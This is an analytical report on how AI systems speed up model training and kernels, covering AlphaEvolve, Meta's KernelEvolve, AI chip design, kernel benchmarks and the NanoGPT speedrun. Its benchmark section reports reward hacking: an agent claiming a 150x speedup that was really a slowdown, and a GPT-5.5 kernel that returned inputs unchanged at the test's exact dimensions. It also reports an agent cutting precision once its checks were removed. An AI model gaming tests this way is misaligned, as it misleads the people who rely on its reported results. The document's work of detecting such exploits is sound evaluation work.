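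The largest percentage improvement comes from FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for one of Google's models, which engineers rarely edit by hand. The kernel became 32% faster (up to 32.5% in the announcement), and the steps just before and after it became 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Google uses this code for inference (running a model after training) but has not published attention's share of the running time, so the saving for the whole model cannot be calculated from the 32% using Amdahl's law.

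AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. This should save chip area and power, and Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. However, Google DeepMind acknowledges that software tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve, so its contribution may have no effect on efficiency.

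All of these figures are gross savings, before subtracting the compute used in the search. A thousand tests of 100 compute-hours each would take 100,000 compute-hours. The search for the tiling rule probably used far less, since timing a kernel is quick, and saving 1% of the compute in a large training run would easily exceed it.

It is unclear how much engineering time the agent saved. Google DeepMind's white paper says that a few days of the agent's experiments replaced several months of expert effort, but the announcement says they replaced weeks.

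### Two meanings of faster matrix multiplication

Gemini's training speedup came from the tiling rule, which reduces the time the chip spends waiting without changing the arithmetic. The speedup is unrelated to the AlphaEvolve result that many articles highlighted, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google DeepMind does not report using that method in training.

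The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that two 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight, with some extra additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

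AlphaTensor, a specialized system that DeepMind presented in 2022, used reinforcement learning to look for matrix multiplication schemes that need fewer multiplications. It found one that needs 47 for 4×4 matrices, but that scheme works only in binary arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Davis writes that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company could not extend it to other kinds of problem.

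AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications works for complex numbers. It was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. The agent modified a standard optimization program in 15 steps until the program could find such schemes. The same approach improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 one, for example, the number of multiplications fell from 93 to 90.

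Saving one multiplication in 49 does not necessarily make training faster. Davis points out that most applications use real numbers, but this scheme requires some complex multiplications even when the matrices are real. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the scheme would need between 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 is complex, and 144, if all of them are. This objection may be out of date, since Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, mentions an independent paper with a 48-multiplication scheme that uses only rational numbers.

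The standard kernels for AI chips don't use Strassen's method either, which is a more basic obstacle. The method is more than half a century old and cuts 64 multiplications to 49, a saving of almost a quarter. But the chips have dedicated units for ordinary multiplication and addition, and Strassen's extra additions require moving more data. Rounding errors also tend to grow, which is a particular concern with the low-precision number formats common in training. Removing one more multiplication, for a saving of 16 instead of 15, is unlikely to make this approach worth using.

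The advantage over Strassen increases as the scheme is applied repeatedly to smaller blocks. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, seven rounds of 4×4 division reduce the blocks to single numbers, and the scheme uses 13% fewer multiplications, since 48/49 to the seventh power is 0.87. But a kernel that divided the matrices that far would leave no blocks for the chip's matrix units to multiply. In practice, it would stop after one or two rounds, which would save 2% to 4% of the multiplications.

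Even if a developer used such a scheme, the published efficiency trend would not show it, because the usual formula for training compute assumes that every matrix multiplication uses the textbook method.

### AlphaEvolve's first year

In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a summary of AlphaEvolve's results since the announcement. It describes the agent as a core component of Google's infrastructure but gives no new figure for Gemini's training. Most of the new results within Google concern storage and engineering time. With AlphaEvolve's changes, Google's Spanner database does 20% less extra writing when it stores data. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler changes that reduced software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. It took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, but Google DeepMind does not say how much these rules speed anything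 up.

Google's chip designers now regularly use AlphaEvolve for the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes one circuit it proposed as highly counterintuitive, so it sounds like AlphaEvolve did more than remove unnecessary bits. But the post gives no figure for the area or power saved and doesn't say whether other tools would have found the circuit.

The largest gains in training speed come from Google's customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, made its force-field models, which predict the forces between atoms, about four times as fast to train and run. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a doubling equals 230 days of progress, roughly 70 times as much as the Gemini result.

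Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's kernels carefully, while Klarna, a payments company, had probably put less work into its training code. Much of Klarna's gain may have come from adopting methods already common at AI companies, which would make it catch-up progress rather than an advance at the frontier. Klarna's model became better as well as faster to train, so the changes probably went beyond kernels.

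Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced a version of AlphaEvolve for business customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Other companies can now measure what AlphaEvolve does for their own code, but this does not let them check the figures for Gemini.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta has too many kernels to tune by hand. It uses more than 1,500 models to choose advertisements, and it runs them on NVIDIA chips, AMD chips and several generations of its own MTIA chips. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another or fail to run. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a conference paper by a team at Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to adapt a kernel to a new platform.

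KernelEvolve describes an agent of the same name that writes these kernels. Like AlphaEvolve, the agent generates many versions, tests them and builds on the best. Each version's score is the running time of the existing code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, divided by the version's own running time. A kernel that gives wrong results scores zero. The agent can also look up chip manuals during the search. It needs them for MTIA in particular, because Meta does not publish the documentation, so outside language models could not have learned from it.

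The speedups on single operations range from 1.25x for retrieving candidate advertisements to 17x for part of a normalization step on MTIA. Others include 4.6x for a plain version of attention in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's language models, and 9.8x for shortening records of user activity.

KernelEvolve's 17x speedup is not directly comparable to AlphaEvolve's 23%, because it is measured against general-purpose PyTorch code rather than a rule written by experts. Against kernels written by experts, the KernelEvolve paper claims only competitive performance. The effect on a whole model could also be small. If an operation took up 1% of a training run, a kernel 17 times as fast would shorten the run by 0.94%, slightly less than the saving AlphaEvolve achieved for Gemini.

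Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a blog post about the same system, reports whole-model figures. Training throughput, the amount of data processed per second, rose by more than 25% for one advertising model on MTIA chips. At 3x a year, that equals at least 74 days of progress. For Andromeda, another advertising model, inference throughput on NVIDIA chips rose by more than 60%, or at least 156 days of progress. Meta says Andromeda's earlier kernels were already highly optimized, which makes its gain the more surprising of the two.

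These gains would be hard to reproduce on a frontier language model. Advertising models use many unusual operations that chip makers' libraries do not cover, while most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which engineers have tuned for years. Each gain also applies to a single model. If the model on MTIA accounted for 2% of Meta's training compute, a 25% rise in its throughput would save 0.4% of the total, equivalent to 1.3 days of progress if efficiency triples each year.

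Meta says KernelEvolve also cuts weeks of engineering work to hours. For many kernels, that time may not count as a saving, because no expert would ever have written them. The compute saved by those kernels is then more fully AI's contribution than in Google's case, where engineers already had a rule and might have improved it themselves.

Some AI-written kernels make it possible to use a chip at all. If Meta's MTIA chip has no kernel for a step that prepares a model's input, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. In one case, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit Meta sets for its advertising systems. A kernel for the missing step gives Meta more usable chips, so its benefit would appear as growth in physical compute.

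### Anthropic's move to AMD chips

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had needed about three days to get Claude running on AMD's chips, with almost no human help. By Anthropic's estimate, such work used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. If these figures are right, the model did the job 60 to 120 times as fast.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, a footnote limits the three-day claim to prompt processing for one Anthropic model on AMD's MI355X chip "at a useful level of performance". Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads its input before it starts to reply. Anthropic has not said whether the work included the stage that generates the reply, or how the speed compares with NVIDIA's chips. The estimate of six to 12 months comes from earlier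 work on other chips and may cover a more complete job.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in impressing buyers, but it could also face legal claims if it misled investors, which may explain the careful footnote. Its account is broadly consistent with an earlier one from July, when its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that one engineer had asked Claude to set up a rack of MI355X chips and left it running over the weekend.

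This contribution saves engineering time, so it cannot be converted into days of trend. It could still increase Anthropic's effective compute by letting the company use new chips earlier. If the AMD chips add 10% to a company's computing capacity and AI-written software makes them available six months sooner, the company has 10% more physical compute for those six months. The advantage ends when engineers would have finished the same work, and algorithmic efficiency stays the same throughout.

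Writing the software faster also makes other limits more important. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that coding agents need chips to test their kernels and that a chip shortage inside AMD has held this work back.

### AI-assisted chip design

OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) that its models had improved circuits for AMD and for OpenAI itself, which developed an AI chip called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. The models work on the code that describes a circuit and look for ways to make the circuit smaller or faster without changing what it does. Engineers then use standard design tools to check that the new version works correctly.

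Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI verbessert Jalapeño und AMDs kommende Prozessoren* reports gains that are local to parts of a chip. In Jalapeño, the logic cells take up 13% less area in the vector unit and 10% less in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier is 15% smaller and needs one clock cycle instead of two. For AMD, a combined measure of power, performance and area improved by up to 14% on individual blocks of a future high-end GPU.

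These percentages apply to parts of a chip, not the whole. If the matrix unit took up 30% of Jalapeño's area, for example, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the chip, and the designers would still have to find a good use for the space. Hardwareluxx warns that a 14% improvement in AMD's blocks does not make the GPU 14% faster. AMD's figure is also "up to" 14%, so it is the best result among the blocks, and the improvements for a future AMD processor were below 10%.

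Jalapeño's savings appear in the manufactured chip, which makes them better supported than those of the 2025 TPU circuit. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design the chip to train new models, so the savings cannot affect training efficiency, but they could make existing models cheaper to run.

The savings in engineering time may matter more. OpenAI says that its work with AMD achieved about a year's worth of additional progress in less than five months. Jalapeño went from the first circuit code to a design ready for manufacturing in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says this usually takes 18 months to two years. He also stresses that a very talented team guided the models, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

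If a company designs one chip nine months faster, it gets that chip's benefits nine months earlier, which is a level gain. If every later generation also takes half as long to design, hardware could improve at a faster rate. That would be a growth gain, but it would appear in the trend for chips, not algorithms. Manufacturing and testing also take time, so halving the design time would not halve the time between generations.

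OpenAI is also trying to use its models to design complete processors. In tests on two small open-source processor designs, the models sometimes got better results by starting over from a written specification than by improving the existing design. But some of the new designs lacked required functions, and the team had not yet fully verified them for manufacturing.

### What companies announce and what they keep secret

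Companies mostly announce their successes. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it beat the best known solution in about 20% of cases and matched it in about 75%. There is no such success rate for the engineering problems, and the four described in the white paper were all successes. Davis complained in 2025 that the company had not published the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve found no improvement, or how much human effort and computing each result took. He found the engineering gains impressive but thought there was too little information to evaluate them.

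Selective reporting also affects the other reports. Meta gives whole-model figures for two advertising models out of more than 1,500, and it presumably chose two on which KernelEvolve worked well. Anyone who treats the published results as typical will probably overestimate what AI systems usually achieve.

Companies also have reason to keep some gains secret, because a developer that can train the same model with less compute has an advantage until its competitors learn how. Google DeepMind's silence about Gemini in its 2026 summary is therefore hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve may have found few further savings in Gemini's training, or Google may prefer not to publish the savings.

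NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that the company uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the gains in its MLPerf results could therefore come from AI-discovered optimizations that the company had no reason to label as such.

Published gains may overstate what a typical attempt achieves because companies announce only their successes. Companies also keep some successes secret, so the published gains may account for only a fraction of what AI has contributed.

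### The reported gains in days of trend

The table below converts each reported saving in computing time to days if the saving covers a whole model or a company's whole computing fleet. The last three columns are blank where a company reported only the effect on a kernel or circuit, or a saving of something other than computing time. Meta's figures are minimums, so the days calculated from them are also minimums.

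Only the first row concerns training a frontier language model, which is what the efficiency trend describes. The days in the other rows only give a sense of size, and they can't be meaningfully added together because they refer to different systems. Gains are generally larger where engineers had probably done less tuning already, although Andromeda is an exception if its earlier kernels were as good as Meta says. Selective reporting could produce the same pattern, since Google probably wouldn't feature a customer whose training became only 1% faster.

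| Optimization | Source | What it saves | Whole-system figure | Days at 1.5x a year | Days at 3x a year | Days at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling rule for Gemini | Google DeepMind | Compute and engineering time | 1% less training time | 9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Scheduling rule | Google DeepMind | Compute | 0.7% of Google's computing resources | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| FlashAttention kernel | Google DeepMind | Compute for inference | | | | |
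| Simplified TPU circuit | Google DeepMind | Chip area and power | | | | |
| 4×4 matrix scheme | Google DeepMind | Multiplications, in theory | | | | |
| Rules for fast memory | Google DeepMind | Engineering time | | | | |
| Spanner and compiler changes | Google DeepMind | Storage | | | | |
| Klarna's transformer model | Google DeepMind | Compute | 2x training speed | 624 | 230 | 110 |
| Schrödinger's force-field models | Google DeepMind | Compute | About 4x training speed | 1,248 | 461 | 220 |
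| KernelEvolve, single operations | *KernelEvolve* | Compute and engineering time | | | | |
| KernelEvolve, advertising model on MTIA | Meta | Compute and engineering time | Over 25% more training throughput | 201 | 74 | 35 |
| KernelEvolve, Andromeda | Meta | Compute for inference and engineering time | Over 60% more inference throughput | 423 | 156 | 75 |
| Claude on AMD chips | Tom's Hardware | Engineering time | | | | |
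| AMD circuit blocks | Hardwareluxx | Power, delay or chip area, and engineering time | | | | |
| Jalapeño circuits | Hardwareluxx | Chip area and engineering time | | | | |

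## Controlled tests of AI-written kernels and training code

Benchmarks largely avoid the selective reporting that makes company accounts hard to interpret, because researchers fix the tasks in advance and report the kernels that failed or ran slowly along with the fast ones. But a speedup is a ratio, so it depends as much on the old code as on the new. Published average speedups for AI-written kernels range from below 1x, meaning the AI's code was slower, to 11x, and the choice of baseline explains much of the difference.

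### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most later work builds on. The test has 250 tasks, each a piece of working PyTorch code. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete models, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

The AI model has to write a replacement that produces the same output in less time. A program compares the outputs on five sets of random inputs and then times both versions. Researchers report the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and faster, or the average speedup of the correct kernels. The average is usually a geometric mean, so a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it cancel out.

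The usual baseline is PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs a separate kernel for each operation and writes every intermediate result to memory. A custom kernel can save time by fusing operations, or doing several in one pass. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, fuses many operations automatically and is usually harder to beat.

In February 2025, the best models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks in one attempt. After several rounds of feedback from error messages and timings, the best success rate rose from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on sequences, but only from 12% to 18% on complete models.

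### Agents trained to write kernels

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a ByteDance model to write GPU kernels, using 6,000 synthetic problems. The agent writes a kernel, compiles it, times it and tries again, with up to 200 steps per task. On KernelBench, its kernels averaged 2.60x the speed of eager PyTorch and 2.11x the speed of torch.compile. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, reached 1.46x the speed of torch.compile in the same loop. A version of the ByteDance model trained to write each kernel in a single attempt, without feedback, reached 0.69x the speed of torch.compile.

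*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher average speedup, 3.70x over eager PyTorch, from an evolutionary search similar to AlphaEvolve's. The two averages are not comparable, because *Kernel-Smith* uses an arithmetic mean and counts every kernel slower than PyTorch as zero. If one kernel were ten times as fast as PyTorch and another took ten times as long, their geometric mean would be 1x, but *Kernel-Smith*'s method would give 5x. Its kernels beat PyTorch on about 70% of tasks, and its average on complete models was only 1.02x.

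### Speedups that exploit the test

An agent that optimizes a score sometimes raises it without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. An early case was the AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. Dai and colleagues write that this system suffered from reward hacking, and they cite a user of X who reran one of its kernels. Sakana's paper reported a 150x speedup for the kernel, but the user found it was three times slower than the original code. If the user is right, the published figure was too high by a factor of about 450. One kernel isn't enough to show how much of the system's overall gain was false. Sakana's researchers later published a benchmark with stricter tests.

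To guard against the same problem, Dai's team prevents its agent from editing the test scripts, searching the web or falling back on PyTorch's own functions. But the team still checks each kernel on five random inputs, as KernelBench does, and that check can miss incorrect kernels.

KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a kernel by GPT-5.5 exploited this on a ReLU task. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. If the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, and it passed with a speedup of 374x. For inputs of any other size, the code ran a real ReLU kernel.

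Another flaw in KernelBench is that the correct output of three tasks is always zero. A model could skip the computation, return zeros, and record a speedup of 30x to 200x with a correct answer. Zhang's team removed these tasks.

### KernelBench with a stronger baseline

To catch kernels that work only on the original inputs, Zhang and colleagues also test them on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They measure how much memory each kernel needs and compare the kernel with a faster version of PyTorch.

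The original baseline did its matrix multiplications at full 32-bit precision. NVIDIA's data-center chips since 2020 can round the numbers to a shorter format called TF32 and process them in dedicated matrix units, which is up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, an AI-written kernel can look fast just by using it.

Zhang's team gave seven leading models five independent attempts at each task, without feedback, and kept the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43x under the original rules. Under the new rules, its average fell to 0.88x, and the other six models ranged from 0.47x to 0.80x.

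On sequences of operations, many of which include a matrix multiplication, the stronger baseline accounts for most of the fall. It cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the additional inputs lowered it only to 0.85x. On single operations, the additional inputs cut the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the baseline then cut it to 0.90x. Some kernels that failed on the additional inputs contained ordinary mistakes rather than tricks. One used a variance formula that is accurate enough for small numbers but loses precision when the inputs are three times larger.

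GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use in 28% of cases. Even a fast kernel can be useless in production if the extra memory it uses means the model no longer fits on the chip.

The 0.88x figure probably understates how useful the kernels are, because it includes many that nobody would deploy. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the tasks, and a developer could use those kernels and keep PyTorch's code for the rest.

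The new baseline may also be unfair to the AI models in some cases. In one task, GPT-5.5 fused the four small operations that follow a matrix multiplication, and its version ran at 0.21x the speed of PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that PyTorch spends about 0.8 milliseconds on the multiplication and 0.15 on the other operations, and they attribute the slowdown to a less efficient fused kernel. That seems too small a cause for a nearly fivefold slowdown. GPT-5.5's code may have been slower because it still did the multiplication at full precision while PyTorch used TF32. Zhang's team acknowledges that the new baseline penalizes models that use NVIDIA's library for multiplications.

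A second experiment avoids this problem by using BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5's speedup over PyTorch with TF32 | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch with TF32 | Speedup over PyTorch in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.90x | 52% | 0.90x |
| Sequences of operations | 0.85x | 65% | 1.63x |
| Complete models | 0.92x | 32% | 1.12x |

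The BF16 results average about 1.2x, weighted by the number of correct kernels. Fusion helps more in this format because the multiplication finishes sooner, so the smaller operations take a larger share of the time. But GPT-5.5 made more errors in BF16, solving 82% to 93% of the tasks at each level, compared with 96% to 99% before.

*KernelBench-Verified* doesn't refute the results of agents that iterate, because GPT-5.5 received no error messages or timings. In the CUDA Agent experiments, the version with feedback was about three times as fast as the one without. Zhang's team also used only one type of GPU and tested inference, not training. However, they expect many results published under KernelBench's original rules to look quite different under theirs. A comparison with torch.compile doesn't remove the doubt, since the compiler leaves TF32 off by default.

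### Agents against an optimized baseline

More recent evidence comes from SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 real models. The baseline is PyTorch code that NVIDIA has optimized but not released, and NVIDIA's site checks and times every submission itself. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, using agents based on Claude Opus 5.5. On the 209 problems the system entered in the public rankings, its kernels averaged 4.40x the speed of the baseline as of November 2026. Agents that iterate can therefore beat optimized PyTorch code, not just an artificially slow version.

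Qu's team also measured how much the baseline affects the reported speedup. On the same day, the same set of kernels scored 4.47x against NVIDIA's baseline on NVIDIA's site and 11.2x against torch.compile on Amazon's own machines. The second figure is about 2.5 times the first. A factor of about 1.19 comes from the higher clock speed of Amazon's chips, and the remaining factor of about 2.11 comes from torch.compile being slower than NVIDIA's baseline.

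Even the 4.40x speedup is measured against code that experts could still improve. The benchmark runs on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA chips, and Qu and colleagues say that software libraries do not yet use its new features for most fused or low-precision operations. Their kernels averaged 4.04x on single operations and 9.19x on low-precision problems, where there was more room to improve. NVIDIA's estimates of the hardware's limits put a perfect kernel at about 10 times the baseline's speed on single operations and 38 times on low-precision problems. In each category, the Amazon search made 73% to 85% of its measured improvement in the first 15% of its running time, as one would expect of one-time gains with an upper limit.

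Correctness was a problem here too. The median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, and the agents write kernels faster than people can review them. One kernel ran at 1.62x the baseline's speed but failed on extreme inputs, so the team replaced it with a reliable one that ran at about 0.48x.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a much larger speedup on a broader task. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

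Because the task stays the same, this is good evidence that Claude has become much better at such work. But the 52x speedup, which would equal 3.6 years of progress at 3x a year, can't carry over to a frontier training run. Higher utilization could speed up a run already at 40% by at most 2.5x. If the whole 52x came from higher utilization, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the peak. Some of the gain may have come from shorter number formats or removing unnecessary work, but either way, the starting code left a lot to improve.

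Suppose Claude raised a program's utilization from 1% to 52%, a 52x speedup equal to 3.6 years of progress at the trend rate. If experts had already tuned the program to 40%, the same final version would be only 1.3x as fast as theirs, which equals 87 days of progress. People could also exceed the human figure with more time, since it covers at most one working day and a company can spend months tuning the code for an important training run.

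### ForgeTrain, a whole training framework

A training framework is the software that runs the training process, including dividing the model and data among chips, coordinating the chips and updating the parameters. Developers often use a general-purpose framework such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, which has to support many models and kinds of hardware. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a new framework from an empty repository for each combination of model and chip. The agent in the main tests on NVIDIA chips was Claude Opus 5.

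The agent first has to reproduce an existing framework so that the recorded intermediate results match to the last bit. It may merge steps or reorder calculations only after that, and only if the model still trains equally well. For example, Megatron-LM goes through all the parameters three times at the end of each training step, and one of the new frameworks does the same work in a single pass. For one small model, the agent overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and finished this part of the work two to three days later.

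| Model | Chips | Utilization with the existing framework | Utilization with the new one | Gain in speed | Days of trend at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5 130M | Huawei Ascend 910 | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 95 |
| MiniCPM5 16B, mixture-of-experts | NVIDIA H100 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% | 54 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | Huawei Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% | 48 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | NVIDIA H100 | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% | 29 |
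| MiniCPM4 0.5B | NVIDIA H100 | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% | 16 |
| MiniCPM5 1B | NVIDIA H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% | 15 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | NVIDIA H100 | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% | 17 |

The new framework was faster in all seven cases, but the gain shrank almost steadily as the existing framework's utilization rose. Where Megatron-LM's utilization was already more than 43%, the agent's gain was only about 5%.

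The team also compared individual kernels with the best expert code. For the backward pass of attention, which computes how the parameters should change, the agent's kernel was about 5% faster than the expert-written FlashAttention-3. For the forward pass, it was about 4% slower. Most of its matrix multiplications ran within a few percent of the speed of NVIDIA's library. Matching such code is impressive, but these differences are much smaller than the 2x to 4x speedups that agents achieve over PyTorch.

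He and colleagues did more than most teams to check that the faster code still trains properly. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on both the new framework and the existing one, and the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226. In three such comparisons, average benchmark scores differed by less than one point. When they removed their system of checks, the agent sped up training by storing part of the calculation at lower precision, without establishing that the model would train equally well.

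The main uncertainty is whether the gains hold at larger scale. The seven results come from small clusters, and He and colleagues have yet to demonstrate the method on larger models. In longer runs, the frameworks gained about 3% over the existing ones on 16 NVIDIA chips and about 10% on 32 Huawei chips. The most comparable results on two chips were 4.9% and 15.5%, although the setups differed somewhat. The gains could shrink further in larger clusters, or the agent could find new savings there.

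### From a test result to a contribution

ForgeTrain measures the speed of a whole training run, but most kernel tests do not. *Kernel-Smith* describes two cases in which AI-written kernels became part of widely used software for running language models. One kernel was 4.78x as fast as the code it replaced, but it typically cut the whole system's response time by about half a percent. The other was 1.36x as fast as the code it replaced and raised the whole system's throughput by 1.85% to 3.00%. Amdahl's law implies that the first kernel replaced a step that took less than 1% of the running time, and the second a step that took about 7% to 11%. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the first gain equals about two days of progress and the second 6 to 10 days, although both gains are in inference.

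A benchmark speedup therefore can't be converted at a fixed rate into days of progress along the efficiency trend. It shows that a model can write correct code that is fast relative to a particular baseline, on a particular chip and with a particular amount of feedback. Estimating its contribution to frontier training also requires knowing whether a developer uses the code, how much of the training run it affects, and what the developer's engineers would have achieved without it. The most relevant baseline is the code that frontier developers run today, but outside researchers can't test against it because the developers keep most of it private.

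## The NanoGPT speedrun, where AI contributions can be counted

Every improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun is public, unlike improvements to frontier developers' training code. Each has a date, a training time and an author, so the contest's list of records shows an efficiency trend on a small scale. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Those four account for roughly 1.5% of the total progress and roughly 8% of the progress since the first of them.

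### Rules and pace

The contest began with Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips and train until the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. They may change the model's design, the optimizer, the kernels and almost anything else, but not the stream of text. Because results vary randomly, contestants must repeat the run enough times to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Changes that affect only speed are exempt from this test.

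The contest measures time on fixed hardware, so its results reflect faster kernels as well as the drop in operations, which Gundlach measured at roughly 1.6-fold a year. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707x total speedup on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2 in 2019, or about 2.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of that speedup came from improvements such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, which do not reduce the number of operations.

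Contributors can also detect very small gains, because they run the old and new code on the same machine. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the contributor's machine the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the difference of 0.52 seconds, a gain of 0.6%, from the official record.

Progress has been uneven. The time fell 15-fold by mid-January 2025, to just under three minutes. From late January to September 2025 it improved by only 13%, a rate of about 1.2x a year. It then nearly halved in the six months to March 2026, a rate of more than 3x a year.

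That acceleration began at about the same time as the first AI-credited record, but a simpler explanation for at least part of it is the arrival of one prolific contributor. ClassicLarry set a first record in July 2025 and went on to set nine of the 16 records from #26 to #41. METR found that ten people account for 90% of the speedup, so one newcomer can change the trend.

### Where the ideas came from

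In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records, which came from 36 contributors, by how deep the idea was and where it originated. A METR researcher reviewed the code changes and discussions with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the classification depends on judgment.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | A new library version or an adjusted setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
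| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Deep | A new idea, or one from an unexpected field | Adding information about each pair of neighboring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |

Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Record #12, for example, cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. The tool is sophisticated, but the contestant mostly just had to switch to it.

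METR attributes a 6.7x speedup to ideas that contestants imported unchanged from papers or libraries, 3.0x to ideas they adapted, and 1.6x to ideas they invented. These make up about 55%, 32% and 14% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. The early records mostly applied methods that were already standard elsewhere. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones.

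Much of the 31x is therefore catch-up progress, and the shares are better evidence about a contest that started far behind than about frontier research. They still suggest that an AI system could contribute a lot to such a trend without deep ideas, just by applying known methods quickly.

### Muon, a small-scale idea that spread

Muon, which Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced in October 2024, is the only improvement METR classifies as a breakthrough. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26x speedup. At the trend rate of 3x a year, that equals 77 days of progress.

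Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon instead computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together. This update is a combination of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal so that the model also learns from the weaker directions.

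Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon avoids this by scaling the update matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1 and then repeating a short calculation, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each singular value s then changes to as + bs³ + cs⁵. After five rounds, a value of 0.1 has become about 0.71 and a value of 0.5 about 0.77, so a fivefold difference has almost disappeared. The result is only approximate, but Jordan and colleagues found that this does not matter. In the speedrun, Muon needed about a third less text than Adam to reach the same loss and added less than 2% to the running time.

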